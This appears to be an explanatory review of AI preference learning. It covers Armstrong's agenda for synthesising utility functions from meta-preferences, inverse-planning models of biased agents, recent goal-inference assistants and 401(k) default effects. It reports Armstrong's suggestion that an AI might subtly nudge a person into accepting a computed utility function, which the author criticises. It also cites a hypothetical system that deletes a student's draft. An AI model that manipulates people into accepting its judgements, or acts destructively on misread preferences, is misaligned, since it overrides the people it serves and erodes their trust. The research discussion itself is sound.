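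Armstrong had already proposed this formula for what he calls identity preferences, which concern the kind of person someone is. Wanting to understand black holes oneself, for example, is different from wanting somebody to understand them. The unwilling delegator's wish to be a person who plans her own evenings is also an identity preference, so the assistant cannot satisfy it by planning an evening for her, however enjoyable. Armstrong would let meta-preferences completely cancel an ordinary preference, but he hesitates to let them completely cancel an identity preference, even one that the person rejects.

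### Constructing the answer

Armstrong says that the procedure "synthesises" a utility function rather than discovers one. Human preferences are contradictory, change easily and leave many questions open, so people have no complete utility function for an AI to find. Some moral realists still believe that a uniquely correct one exists. Armstrong replies that none of them has an effective method for finding it, and that it would be dangerous to design an AI as though they had one.

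Armstrong gives two practical reasons for using a utility function. Utility functions are easier to carry over to new situations, and they are less likely to drift when an agent modifies itself. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long in any case, and would rather start from a decent utility function than let preferences change until they settle.

Armstrong wants the result to be adequate. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), the precursor to the agenda, sets two conditions for this. The outcome must not be a disaster by the person's current values, and any strong value or meta-value must have a strong influence unless her other values weigh heavily against it. Armstrong distrusts elegant theories because they tend to achieve their simplicity by leaving values out.

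The procedure corrects factual errors but not flaws of character. If a woman wants to date a man because she thinks he would make her happy and respected, the synthesis keeps her preferences for happiness and respect, and steers her away from him if she is mistaken. If she is a bigot, her utility function will be bigoted too, unless she has meta-preferences against bigotry. The result is therefore closer to what she would endorse if she knew the facts than to what an outsider would consider good for her.

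### How meta-preferences change the weights

In the 2019 agenda, a meta-preference adjusts the weights of the preferences below it. The system first combines the meta-preferences about a desire, then uses the result to raise or lower that desire's weight. This requires an ordering in which each meta-preference refers only to preferences below it. A meta-preference does not always override the preferences below it. Armstrong says that a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person, much as Franklin and colleagues had urged caution about weak meta-preferences.

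The arithmetic comes from the precursor, in which the AI estimates a weight W(v) of zero or more for every statement v that a person might agree with. It also estimates how far each statement endorses others, on a scale from −1 to 1. Armstrong explained the scale in a comment under *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. "I want to be thin" endorses slimness, "I want to be fat" endorses its opposite, and "I don't want to care about my weight" negatively endorses both. Rejecting a desire is different from having the opposite desire, so a negative endorsement can reduce a weight to zero but not below it.

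To find the adjusted weights, put all the statements in some order and work through them. Each statement keeps its own weight plus the endorsements of the statements before it, with a floor at zero. Written out, for an order σ, this is

W_σ(v) = max(0, W(v) + Σ W_σ(u) · θ(u, v))

where the sum runs over every statement u that comes before v, and θ(u, v) is u's endorsement of v. Then average the results over every possible order. Armstrong averages because people's values may refer to one another in circles, in which case no order is the natural one. He invited readers who were not interested in the maths to skip this part, since it held no real insight.

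The rule for combining preferences can determine what a person turns out to want. Armstrong uses the example of someone torn between eating bacon and staying slim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preference for bacon has a weight of 0.8 and the preference for slimness has a weight of 0.5. The person also holds the meta-preference "short-term desires should count for less", which has a weight of 0.5, and its endorsement of the bacon preference is −0.8.

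| Rule | Bacon | Slimness | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-preference applied first, from the top level down | 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 | Slimness |
| Average over all six orders | (3 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.8) / 6 = 0.6 | 0.5 | Bacon |

The meta-preference comes before bacon in three of the six orders and after it in the other three, too late to have any effect. Given the same information about this person's mind, an AI that works from the top level down would help them resist bacon, while an AI that averages would serve it.

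This doesn't depend on finely chosen numbers either. If the meta-preference has weight w and everything else stays the same, bacon falls below slimness once w passes 0.375 under the top-down rule, but only once it passes 0.75 under the averaged rule. The two rules give opposite answers for any w between these values.

Averaging also means that a lone meta-preference, however strong, can remove at most half of a desire's weight, because it comes after the desire in half the orders. Suppose Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a craving with a weight of 1 and a desire to refrain with a weight of 0.4. If his only meta-preference is a rejection of the craving, the craving keeps a weight of at least 0.5 and always wins. That looks like the wrong answer for a person whom philosophers invented to illustrate meta-preferences. The top-down rule gives the right answer in his case, but it also allows a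 sufficiently strong meta-preference to erase a desire completely, which is worrying if the meta-preference is foolish.

Armstrong knows the synthesis leaves many such choices open. He hopes they will not matter much, because any reasonable version should avoid disaster. The choice of rule can also matter less when a compromise is available. If eating bacon at weekends gave this person 70% of the pleasure and 70% of the slimness, it would beat both extremes under either rule, scoring 0.63 under the top-down rule and 0.77 under the averaged one. The rule matters most when a person has to choose one thing or the other, as an addict often does.

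### Whose weights, and when?

In the precursor, W(v) is a forecast. The person may have no opinion yet on some question, such as whether to stay slim by liposuction, so Armstrong looks at the opinions she would form in a range of futures and averages them:

W(v) = E[ ∫ γᵗ w(v, t) dt / ∫ γᵗ dt ]

Here w(v, t) is the weight that v would have at time t, and γ discounts later opinions. He suggests γ = 0.999 with time in days, so an opinion held about 690 days from now counts half as much as one held today. The average has to leave out futures in which the AI has influenced her. The average also depends on how she comes across the question. For example, her opinion of liposuction might depend on whether the description she reads begins by calling it a cheat for lazy people or by talking about efficient people. Armstrong said he had not yet defined the right set of futures, and called this a critical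 problem.

Armstrong's dieting example shows how forecasting can lead an AI to discount a desire that a person endorses. Someone who sees himself as disciplined puts a high weight on slimness now. The AI predicts that he will find dieting unpleasant, give up, and come to accept his foibles, so it assigns slimness a low weight from the start. This treats an expected failure to keep dieting as a considered change of mind. He may be wiser once he accepts his foibles, or he may only have stopped trying, and the forecast is the same in both cases.

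By 2019 Armstrong had based the synthesis on a person's preferences at or around one moment. This avoids counting a dieter's future lapses against his current preference to diet, but the chosen moment may be one when he is tempted by food. Armstrong considers averaging over a period instead, and notes that a short period leaves the result sensitive to passing urges, while a long one allows more drift and manipulation.

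People can also have preferences about the synthesis itself. A philosopher might want higher-order preferences to count for more. Armstrong would first combine such views by the standard method and then use the result to alter the method. He allows preferences about how the synthesis works, such as "simple preferences should get extra weight", but not preferences that dictate its outcome, such as "my utility function should be simple". In the bacon example, a person's view about top-down and averaged rules could in principle decide which rule applies. Armstrong doubts that many people have strong intuitions about such a technical question, and suspects that those who do will mostly be trying to benefit some particular desire.

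### A robot with preferences about its preferences

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) works through the procedure for an imaginary robot that sorts "rubes" (red cubes) and "bleggs" (blue eggs) from a conveyor belt. When asked, the robot prefers a rube in the rube bin to one in the blegg bin with weight 20. It ranks a rube on the floor between the two, with a weight of 12 separating it from each. These weights are inconsistent, since two steps of 12 make 24, not 20. A fitting formula gives compromise values of 10.46 for a rube in the rube bin and −10.46 for one in the blegg bin. The robot cares less about bleggs, so each weight is 3 lower and the corresponding values are 8.60 and −8.60.

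The formula gives stranger results for the conveyor belt. The robot dislikes seeing any object move one step to the right, with weight 1, so the value of a blegg ought to start at 0 and fall to −1, −2 and −3 along the belt, then to −4 as it leaves the room. But the robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and one on the floor, so the formula has nothing to connect the two and sets the average value of each group to zero. The belt values then run from +2 down to −2, which makes a blegg at the start of the belt worth more than one on the floor, although the robot never expressed that preference.

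One of the robot's meta-preferences, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. Only two preferences don't involve the bins, and their weights are 2 and 1, so this meta-preference reduces both to zero and the odd values disappear. A weight of 2 is enough, even though the belt values include a penalty of 4.44 for letting a rube leave the room, because meta-preferences change the weights that go into the formula, not the utilities that come out. Another meta-preference, with weight 1, is that rubes and bleggs should matter equally. It lowers each rube weight by 1 and raises each blegg weight by 1, which leaves a gap of 1 between them. Closing the gap would have required a weight of 1.5.

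The robot also has a meta-preference about the synthesis. Its answers vary with the wording of the question, and it wants the system to reduce each weight by the amount of that variation. Armstrong combines the result of this adjusted method with the standard result, using the meta-preference's weight for the first and a default weight for the second. The designer has to set the default weight, because it cannot be derived from the robot's own preferences.

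The model checks the arithmetic of steps 3 to 5 but does not test the earlier steps. Armstrong wrote down the robot's preferences himself instead of inferring them. He also acknowledges that he put in unimportant differences between questions and then asserted that machine learning would recognise them as unimportant. The belt episode is only partly encouraging, because the robot happened to have a meta-preference that removed an artefact of the formula. A person without such a meta-preference would be left with preferences she never had.

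### What could count as getting it wrong?

In a comment on the agenda, the AI alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argued that the utility function is part of the AI's model of a person, not part of the person. In his view, a person is a collection of atoms and has preferences only under some simplified description of those atoms. Once designers have fixed the description and the learning procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" against which the AI can check its answer. The best it can do, he concluded, is model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he used the word "synthesising". He suggested a softer wording, in which people lack *consistent* preferences and the AI looks for a good approximation to their inconsistent ones.

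The point applies more strongly to the later steps than to the earlier ones. Given Armstrong's definition, it is a matter of fact whether a woman's mental model contains a comparison between two walks home, and a system could be wrong about it. No fact about anyone's mind settles whether bacon should end up at 0.4 or 0.6. Armstrong does keep one kind of check on the finished result, which is to compare it with some very general judgements that fit poorly into the weighted sum, such as a fear of outcomes that look attractive but are really terrible. This check could catch a catastrophic result but is unlikely to catch a smaller error, such as a wrong value for bacon.

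Steiner made a different criticism in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019). He recalled that image recognition researchers spent years designing features by hand before large models with more computing power and almost no hand-made features beat them. Armstrong's agenda struck him as mainly a list of hand-made parts. He was especially doubtful about the upper levels, because people often make claims about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, and he would trust an AI less the more steps of such reasoning it took.

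This second worry is serious for anyone who wants to use meta-preferences. A person gets daily feedback on her first-order preferences, such as when a meal turns out well or an evening drags, but she rarely finds out what would happen if a meta-preference like "short-term desires should count for less" were applied throughout her life. Her meta-preferences may therefore be less reliable than the desires they are supposed to correct. The first worry seems weaker. A large model may well learn to extract preferences better than any hand-made module, but it would still need a way to decide whether to average or to work from the top down. Steiner pointed out to a commenter that training data do not determine how to generalise beyond them.

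### Philosophy and lock-in

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on philosophical problems in AI safety, questioned the step that extends partial preferences to new situations. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences but cannot say whether an arbitrary physical system contains any. He called this a very hard philosophical problem and saw no way for standard machine learning to solve it. People extend such concepts by doing philosophy, he argued, so an AI might have to learn how they do that. Armstrong replied that the problem belonged with the question of what mental symbols refer to, which moves it to an earlier step but does not make it easier. He agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it.

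Wei Dai pursued this point in the comments on *A theory of human values*, asking whether an AI would have to learn philosophy from someone like William MacAskill, a philosopher who tries to work out his values by argument, to extract his meta-preferences correctly. Armstrong thought that an AI could simulate MacAskill until MacAskill was satisfied, but that Armstrong's own system would more likely produce something MacAskill would half recognise and find rather patched together. Armstrong considers that result adequate, but for someone who thinks that philosophical questions have right answers, it means stopping before finding them.

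Wei Dai worried about lock-in, in which a powerful AI permanently fixes human values while people are still confused about them. He wrote that many people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences", which Armstrong's scheme would use to settle their final preferences. He thought such schemes were needed only because developers were racing to build powerful AI, and he hoped for coordination that would leave time for philosophy. Armstrong answered that he would defer to a moral theory if someone produced compelling reasons for it, and that he would give more weight to ordinary preferences where meta-preferences were terrible.

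That last reply is sensible, but it is a large concession. Somebody must decide which meta-preferences are terrible, and the person who holds them will presumably disagree, so her own endorsement no longer determines which of her desires count.

People who disagree about what to do tend to disagree about how to decide as well. Armstrong's example of conflict at the meta-level is a person who wants a simple moral system but also thinks, about equally strongly, that values are fragile and need protecting in all their detail. Two people who differ over delegating may differ just as much over whether calm reflection should outrank habit. Each higher level gives them another thing to disagree about, and Watson found much the same problem in Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires. Armstrong ends the regress with a default method that he admits is somewhat arbitrary. He compares himself to someone who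 starts the design of a racing car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and lets an AI change the rest.

### Preferences that resist the procedure

Some meta-preferences refer to themselves. For example, "All simple meta-preferences should count for less" is a simple meta-preference, so it implies that its own weight should be lower. The precursor handles the most direct cases by setting every statement's endorsement of itself to zero, and it handles longer circles by averaging the weights over the possible orders of the statements. Suppose A and B each have weight 1 and each fully rejects the other. Whichever comes first keeps its weight and reduces the other's to 0, so both average 0.5.

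A reader of *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* suggested replacing the average with a series of levels, each applied only to the one below, and seeing what the weights converge to as levels are added. For A and B, the weights never converge. Both start at 1, drop to 0 when each statement rejects the other at full weight, and return to 1 when neither has any weight left to reject the other. The 2019 top-down method cannot be applied here because neither statement is above the other, and Armstrong left such cases as an open problem.

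A more common difficulty is that people dislike being told what they want, which Armstrong called "You're not the boss of me!" in 2018. Many people would insist on principle that any utility function the AI computed for them was not theirs. He was unsure how much this mattered. The AI may as well ignore an objection that applies equally to every utility function, since it gives no reason to prefer one to another. If someone would object to some more than others, the AI can also try to minimize the strength of her objection.

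By 2019 Armstrong took the problem more seriously. He suggested that people might object to how the answer was imposed on them rather than to its content, in which case taking part in its construction could help. He also suggested that, if the utility function seemed safe enough, the AI might subtly nudge the person into accepting it. A commenter asked why the AI should not simply let the person change the utility function, and warned that she would trust the AI less if she discovered the nudging. The commenter's argument is stronger, because wanting the last word about one's own desires is itself a meta-preference, probably a strong one in most people, and a procedure meant to respect meta-preferences should not start by talking people out of it.

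### What became of the agenda

Armstrong wanted others to make the ideas rigorous, turn them into code and test them. When a reader asked for open problems, he pointed to the toy model and said the task was to make it work better and more generally. That model and his example from population ethics are both calculations on invented weights, and neither includes a system that learns a preference from a person. He published a much simplified version of the agenda in November 2019 and a further outline of a preference algorithm in April 2021.

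By 2022 Armstrong had turned to one part of the problem, "model splintering", which happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. He discusses it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Physicists faced something similar when they gave up the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and had to restate their earlier results in a new framework. The same problem arises on a small scale for the robot in the toy model when purple cubes appear on its belt. Armstrong lists three ways of extending its utility function to them but can't say which is right. This later work concerns how to extend a preference to new circumstances and does not address whether the person endorses that preference.

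Every other step in the proposal depends on reading comparisons out of a person's mental models, which would require something like a far better brain scanner. In the meantime, Armstrong proposes treating ordinary evidence as a clue to those models. A person's stated preferences can stand in for her partial preferences when she is likely to be honest about what she is thinking. Her choices can too, but only for the options and considerations she had in mind when she chose. Each inference assumes a link between the evidence and the model, and researchers can test some of these assumptions.

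## Inferring preferences and biases together in simulated agents

Another way to connect behaviour to preferences is to write the connection as a computer program. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this with simulated people who differ in what they like, what they believe and how heavily they discount the future. The program calculates how likely each person would be to take the path an observer saw. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each combination of tastes, beliefs and biases.

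Their motivating case is someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A system could predict every cigarette the person smokes and still fail to identify what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem doesn't rule the method out, because the method considers only a few kinds of planner, and this restriction supplies assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour.

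### A family of agents

Each agent in the family is a list of five things:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

The utility function U serves as a reward function, and p(s) represents the agent's beliefs about the world, such as whether a shop is open. The agent's type Y specifies whether it discounts the future and, if so, whether it foresees the effects of discounting. The parameter k sets how steeply it discounts, and α sets how reliably it picks the better option.

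Under hyperbolic discounting, an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. This formula differs from the earlier one for present bias but produces the same kind of reversal. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is discounted to $55. But $110 in 31 days (discounted to $3.44) beats $100 in 30 days ($3.23).

In state s, the agent chooses action a with probability

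C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(a; s, d))

where EU is the action's expected utility, seen from d steps earlier:

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when α is large it almost always takes the best option. The last term covers what happens after the current action, so it depends on what the agent expects to do next. A naive agent assumes that its future self will value the options as it does now, and draws its next action a′ from C(s′, d + 1). A sophisticated agent knows that it will restart its discounting at every step, and draws a′ from C(s′, 0). Both agents actually act with d = 0, so only the sophisticated agent predicts itself correctly.

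For an agent that knows its surroundings, the likelihood of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(a₀, …, a_T | θ) = C_θ(a₀; s₀, 0) × … × C_θ(a_T; s_T, 0)

Bayes' rule combines this with a prior:

P(θ | a₀, …, a_T) ∝ P(a₀, …, a_T | θ) · P(θ)

The prior treats all values within fixed limits as equally likely. Evans and colleagues divide each range into a grid and compute the result exactly.

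### Two walks to lunch

Alice wants lunch and can choose between a nearby vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of the same donut chain, D1 and D2. She takes the shortest path towards the cafe, which runs past D2, where she stops and eats donuts. This is a poor path whatever she prefers, since D1 was closer than D2 and she stopped before reaching the cafe. Beth has similar tastes but reaches the cafe by taking a longer route that avoids D2.

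Some invented numbers show how the same tastes can produce both walks. Let donuts be worth 10 and lunch at the cafe 24, with k = 1 and no random errors. From the starting point, the options look like this:

| Option | Steps | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Donuts at D1 | 5 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| Donuts at D2 | 6 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| Cafe by the short route, past D2 | 9 | 24/10 = 2.40 |
| Cafe by the long route | 11 | 24/12 = 2.00 |

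Alice is naive, so she sets out on the short route expecting to reach the cafe. But when she is one step from D2 and four from the cafe, the donuts are worth 10/2 = 5 to her and the cafe only 24/5 = 4.8, so she goes to D2 instead. Beth is sophisticated and predicts that she would do the same. For her, the short route ends at D2 and is worth 1.43, so the long route is her best remaining option.

An observer who knew that donuts were worth 10 and that k = 1 could infer limits on the cafe's value from what Alice and Beth did. Alice headed for the cafe, so it must be worth more than about 16.7, but she gave in, so it must be worth less than 25. Beth's detour makes sense only if the cafe is worth between 20 and 25, because below 20 she would settle for D1 and above 25 she could trust herself to walk past D2. In the calculations of Evans and colleagues, too, the cafe has to be worth more than the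 donuts, but not so much more that the donuts stop being tempting.

The inference depends on the street plan, because without the long route, the Beth in this example would go straight to D1, just as someone who simply preferred donuts would.

### Why a detour is evidence

All Beth gains by walking two extra steps is that she avoids passing D2. The detour makes sense only if she expects that she would want donuts when she got there and, on setting out, would rather not act on that desire. Like the unwilling addict's struggle against his craving, her detour is directed against a desire, which makes it evidence that she does not endorse that desire.

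The evidence is not conclusive, because Beth's formal description contains no attitude towards her desires. It contains only a value for each restaurant, a discount rate and an accurate forecast, which are enough to produce the detour. To read the detour as a rejection of the donut craving, we have to assume that Beth's preferences when she sets out represent what she really wants, and that the preferences she would have beside D2 do not. The detour also doesn't show whether she wants to be rid of the craving or only to avoid acting on it.

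The absence of a detour is even weaker evidence of an agent's meta-preferences. Alice may regret eating the donuts, but she took no detour because she didn't foresee eating them. If the unwilling delegator's desire is stable, she will never take a detour either, because she has no lapse to foresee.

A false belief can also produce Beth's path. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading there thinking it was open. In the model, this explains her path well only if she both strongly believed the shop was open and liked noodles a lot.

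### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to find out whether people explain these walks in the same way. In the first, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's path or Beth's and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They knew that the walker was familiar with the area, and they had already seen two episodes suggesting a preference for the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. Wanting variety, liking a long walk and preferring donuts all scored lower. Since the earlier episodes had largely revealed the walker's preference, this experiment tested whether people recognise a bias once they know the preference.

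In the second experiment, which removed that help, 31 people wrote their own explanations of Alice's path and 40 wrote explanations of Beth's. The researchers sorted these into four categories. The model's three leading explanations for each path matched the participants'. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation, partly because temptation explains a path only if the cafe's value falls in a narrow range, such as 20 to 25 in Beth's case. A single walk by a stranger is therefore weak evidence of present bias.

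In the third experiment, 50 people saw three episodes in which the same agent ate donuts twice and took Beth's detour to the cafe once, and 54% of them judged that the agent preferred the cafe. The model gave this preference a probability of 0.59, which rose when the prior made very erratic agents less likely. A model that assumed agents were time-consistent inferred that the agent preferred donuts, and could explain the detour only as a random error.

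Evans and colleagues report that last result with a 95% confidence interval of ±7 points, but for 50 people 7 points is about one standard error, √(0.54 × 0.46/50). The correct interval is roughly 40% to 68%, so the experiment does not establish that most people would pick the cafe. It is still evidence against the idea that people equate what someone prefers with what she chooses most often, since about half of the participants did not.

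Alice and Beth are figures on a grid, so there is also no fact about what they really wanted. The model's agreement with human judges shows that it reproduces everyday explanations of behaviour, not that those explanations are correct. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority for later work.

### What the modeller decides

A modeller can separate a named bias from an agent's preferences when the environment offers the right detours, but only among the kinds of agents the model includes. For example, the model doesn't allow α to be negative, so it excludes, before any data are collected, a version of Beth with reversed preferences who hates the cafe and reliably picks what she hates.

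The modeller also decides that U is the preference and discounting is the error. An assistant that accepts this would steer Alice onto the long route, while one that prioritised what Alice wants when she is beside D2 would leave her alone. Her path gives no reason to favour either assistant. By contrast, *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) treats disappointment aversion, the tendency to give extra weight to outcomes that turn out worse than expected, as part of a person's preferences, and judges a language model's recommendations by how well they respect it. One could as easily treat disappointment aversion as an error and discounting as a preference.

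An engineer who has decided that discounting is an error may be unable to remove it, even knowing its exact form. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the problem of discounting with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 to a person at home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive agent therefore buys the membership and goes home, while a sophisticated agent never buys it.

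A second woman discounts in the same way but has different (invented) rewards: +1 for owning a membership, −1 for exercising and nothing afterwards. If both women are naive, each values buying at +1 and, once at the gym, values exercising at −1, so they behave identically, including how often they slip. Without discounting, however, the first would exercise, for a gain of 14, while the second would still go home.

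Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where episodes end after a limited number of steps. Even unlimited data on a hyperbolic discounter leave her rewards too uncertain to work out what she would do if she discounted at a constant rate. Their only exception is when the two ways of discounting agree about the first step. Observing a new choice can help, however. If the gym let the women commit today to a session tomorrow, the first would accept (−16/2 + 30/3 = +2) and the second would refuse (−1/2). The restaurant model needs fewer choices because it assigns value to restaurants and none to, say, enjoying a longer walk.

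### Two sets of desires in one agent

Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, comes closer to representing an unendorsed desire, because his agents have two reward functions. System 1 is fast and automatic, and values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. System 2 decides, but pays a cost for overriding what system 1 wants:

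V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ · (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

Here a* is system 1's favourite action and ψ is the cost of self-control. The donut scores −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so the agent eats kale if ψ is at most 2. For a snack to be eaten tomorrow, the limit rises to 2γ₂/γ₁, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two systems' discount factors. Peysakhovich's simulations use 0.6 and 0.99, which gives a limit of 3.3. An agent with ψ = 3 therefore eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

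On a grid, these agents also walk around the donut to reach the kale. Peysakhovich gave an inverse reinforcement learning program their paths and true discount rates. When the program modelled the agent as rational, it inferred that the agent liked donuts, because agents that started next to a donut ate it. When it used the correct two-system model, it inferred that only system 1 liked them. It sometimes made the same error again when it used the wrong two-system model.

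Even with the two-system model, we can't tell from behaviour which system the person sides with. In the version where system 1 foresees what the agent will do, the agent maximises V₂ + ψV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the systems' total discounted rewards. Dividing by ψ gives V₁ + V₂/ψ, which is the same rule with the systems' roles exchanged. Behaviour can show that one set of desires is more patient than the other, but not that the person endorses it. Peysakhovich says openly that his model gives a clear standard of welfare provided we assume that system 2's utility is the person's true utility. System 2's preferences are also not meta-preferences, since they are about donuts and kale rather than about system 1.

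### Learning the bias instead of naming it

Modelling the wrong bias can be worse than modelling none. For example, a graduate student might start a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still miss the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that modelled only time discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that such a system might delete her draft so that she could enjoy rewriting it.

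They therefore tried to learn the planner from data, by training a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations by simulated agents in small grid mazes. The demonstrators included optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident agents, each with and without random noise. One algorithm first learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. Another had no known rewards, so it started from a planner that imitated an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The score is the share of the possible reward that an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

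| How the system models planning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimal choice | 67.0% |
| Neural planner, assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Neural planner, learned from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Neural planner, learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal choice | 71.9% |

Learning a demonstrator's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural planner was inaccurate. On optimal demonstrators, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned ones about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and recommended a compromise that combines data with known human biases. Their averages weaken that conclusion, since the exact planner did badly on four of the six kinds of demonstrator that made random errors. It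 scored 96% or more on the noise-free naive and sophisticated agents, about 48% on the noisy versions of both, and under 9% on a noisy agent with no other bias.

The 2.6% figure is the most relevant to the identification problem. Without either known rewards or the assumption that people plan fairly well, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, roughly as the impossibility theorem suggests. Shah and colleagues could score the results only because they had programmed the true rewards themselves, which nobody can do for a person.

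### Goal inference in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have continued to model particular biases. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) use an agent's actions to estimate which objects it tends to overlook. They test the method on simulated agents in driving scenes recorded on real roads. Treating inattention as an error seems reasonable here, since few drivers want to overlook a cyclist.

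Others use language models to supply parts of the Bayesian calculation that Evans and colleagues wrote by hand. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates possible preferences for an agent and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of agent model, including which beliefs and goals it needs, but assumes that the agent acts rationally given that model. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also takes its likelihoods from a language model, but its framework discounts at a constant rate and so cannot account for Alice's reversal. A language model trained on many stories about people who break their diets might still rate her path as plausible, but the calculation would have no variable for recording it as a lapse.

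These methods infer an agent's goals and beliefs, but not whether the agent endorses those goals. Work on personal assistants comes closer to inferring endorsement. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a system that infers people's long-term goals from a week of screenshots. A language model groups clicks into actions, actions into activities and activities into "strivings", such as building a professional identity through game development. Because the same action can serve many goals, users answer twelve questions about their lives beforehand and can edit the results.

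Fourteen participants rated, from −3 to +3, whether each striving reflected their priorities rather than just what they happened to do. The average was 1.46 with the questionnaire and 1.16 without it. When Tempo skipped both the questionnaire and the intermediate levels, one participant complained that many of the goals were just things he did, like watching YouTube. The rating is close to a measure of endorsement, but it was collected to evaluate Tempo, which has no separate variable for endorsement. A user who deletes a striving may mean that she doesn't have that goal, or that she has it and wishes she didn't.

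The participants also changed their behaviour because Tempo was monitoring them. One worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. Like Beth's detour, these steps may reveal desires the participants would rather not act on. They may equally reveal a wish to look diligent. Sapkota and colleagues warn that the resulting profile may describe the person a participant aspires to be.

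*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) has users type in what they intend to do, so its assistant doesn't have to infer it. The assistant then nudges them when their screen activity departs from that intention. *Deep Personalization* (2026) prompts a language model to condense rules learned from a user's behaviour into insights about the user's intentions and when they want help, but not about whether the user approves of those intentions. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the phrase "second-order preference" in a different sense, to mean how strongly someone prefers one option to another, which the method estimates from how fast people answer.

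Of these recent works, only *Constructive Alignment* (2026) has a separate term for endorsement. The term, D_refl(τ; θ_T), measures how dissatisfied a person is with a course of events τ when she looks back on it with her final preferences θ_T. The paper leaves open how to elicit or infer it. Every model of Alice has to specify which of her selves counts, and this definition uses the last one. Whether she should have turned in at D2 would then depend on what she thinks of it afterwards.

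## Revealed and normative preference in retirement-savings records

Programmers chose the preferences of Alice and Beth, who exist only on a grid, whereas retirement-savings records cover real workers and real money. The records also provide something close to an experiment, because some American employers have changed how workers join the company savings plan without changing the plan itself.

In a 401(k) plan, a worker invests part of her pay, and the employer often adds a matching contribution. Under an opt-in rule, a new worker stays out unless she enrols. Under an opt-out rule, the employer enrols her unless she declines. Workers are free to join or stay out under either rule, so if their choices simply reflected their preferences, about the same share should participate under both.

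Beshears and colleagues report enrolment at four firms that switched their retirement-savings plans from opt-in to opt-out. Six months after hire, 25–43% of workers had enrolled under opt-in, compared with 86–96% under opt-out, an increase of 50 to 67 percentage points at each firm. If we treat these records as revealed preferences, we would conclude that most workers prefer to stay out of the plan under opt-in but that nearly all prefer to be in it under opt-out.

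### Five warning signs

Beshears and colleagues take some choices to reveal what a person wants, such as a ten-year-old's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla. They list five circumstances that make a choice a worse guide to someone's interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices over time.

Passive choice means accepting a default someone else has set. A worker may know the default is wrong for her and intend to change it soon. Each day of delay costs her almost nothing, so she keeps putting it off, and the total cost becomes large. Another worker may accept the same default because she thinks her employer is recommending it. Their records are the same, but only the first worker already disagrees with what she is doing.

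Complexity delays decisions, steers people towards simpler options and adds errors. Two firms offered workers who had not joined their retirement plan one ready-made combination of contribution rate and investments. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though all the other combinations remained available. Distant consequences also make a decision complex. A low savings rate could reflect impatience in a worker who has a realistic idea of her future medical bills, or it could come from a patient worker who badly underestimates them.

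People often correct their mistakes through experience. They learn to pay credit card bills on time after being charged late fees, but a 40-year-old worker gets no comparable feedback on whether she is saving enough. People also seem to learn little from others' misfortunes. The bankruptcies of Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing wiped out retirement savings held in those companies' stock, but workers elsewhere did little to reduce their own holdings of employer stock.

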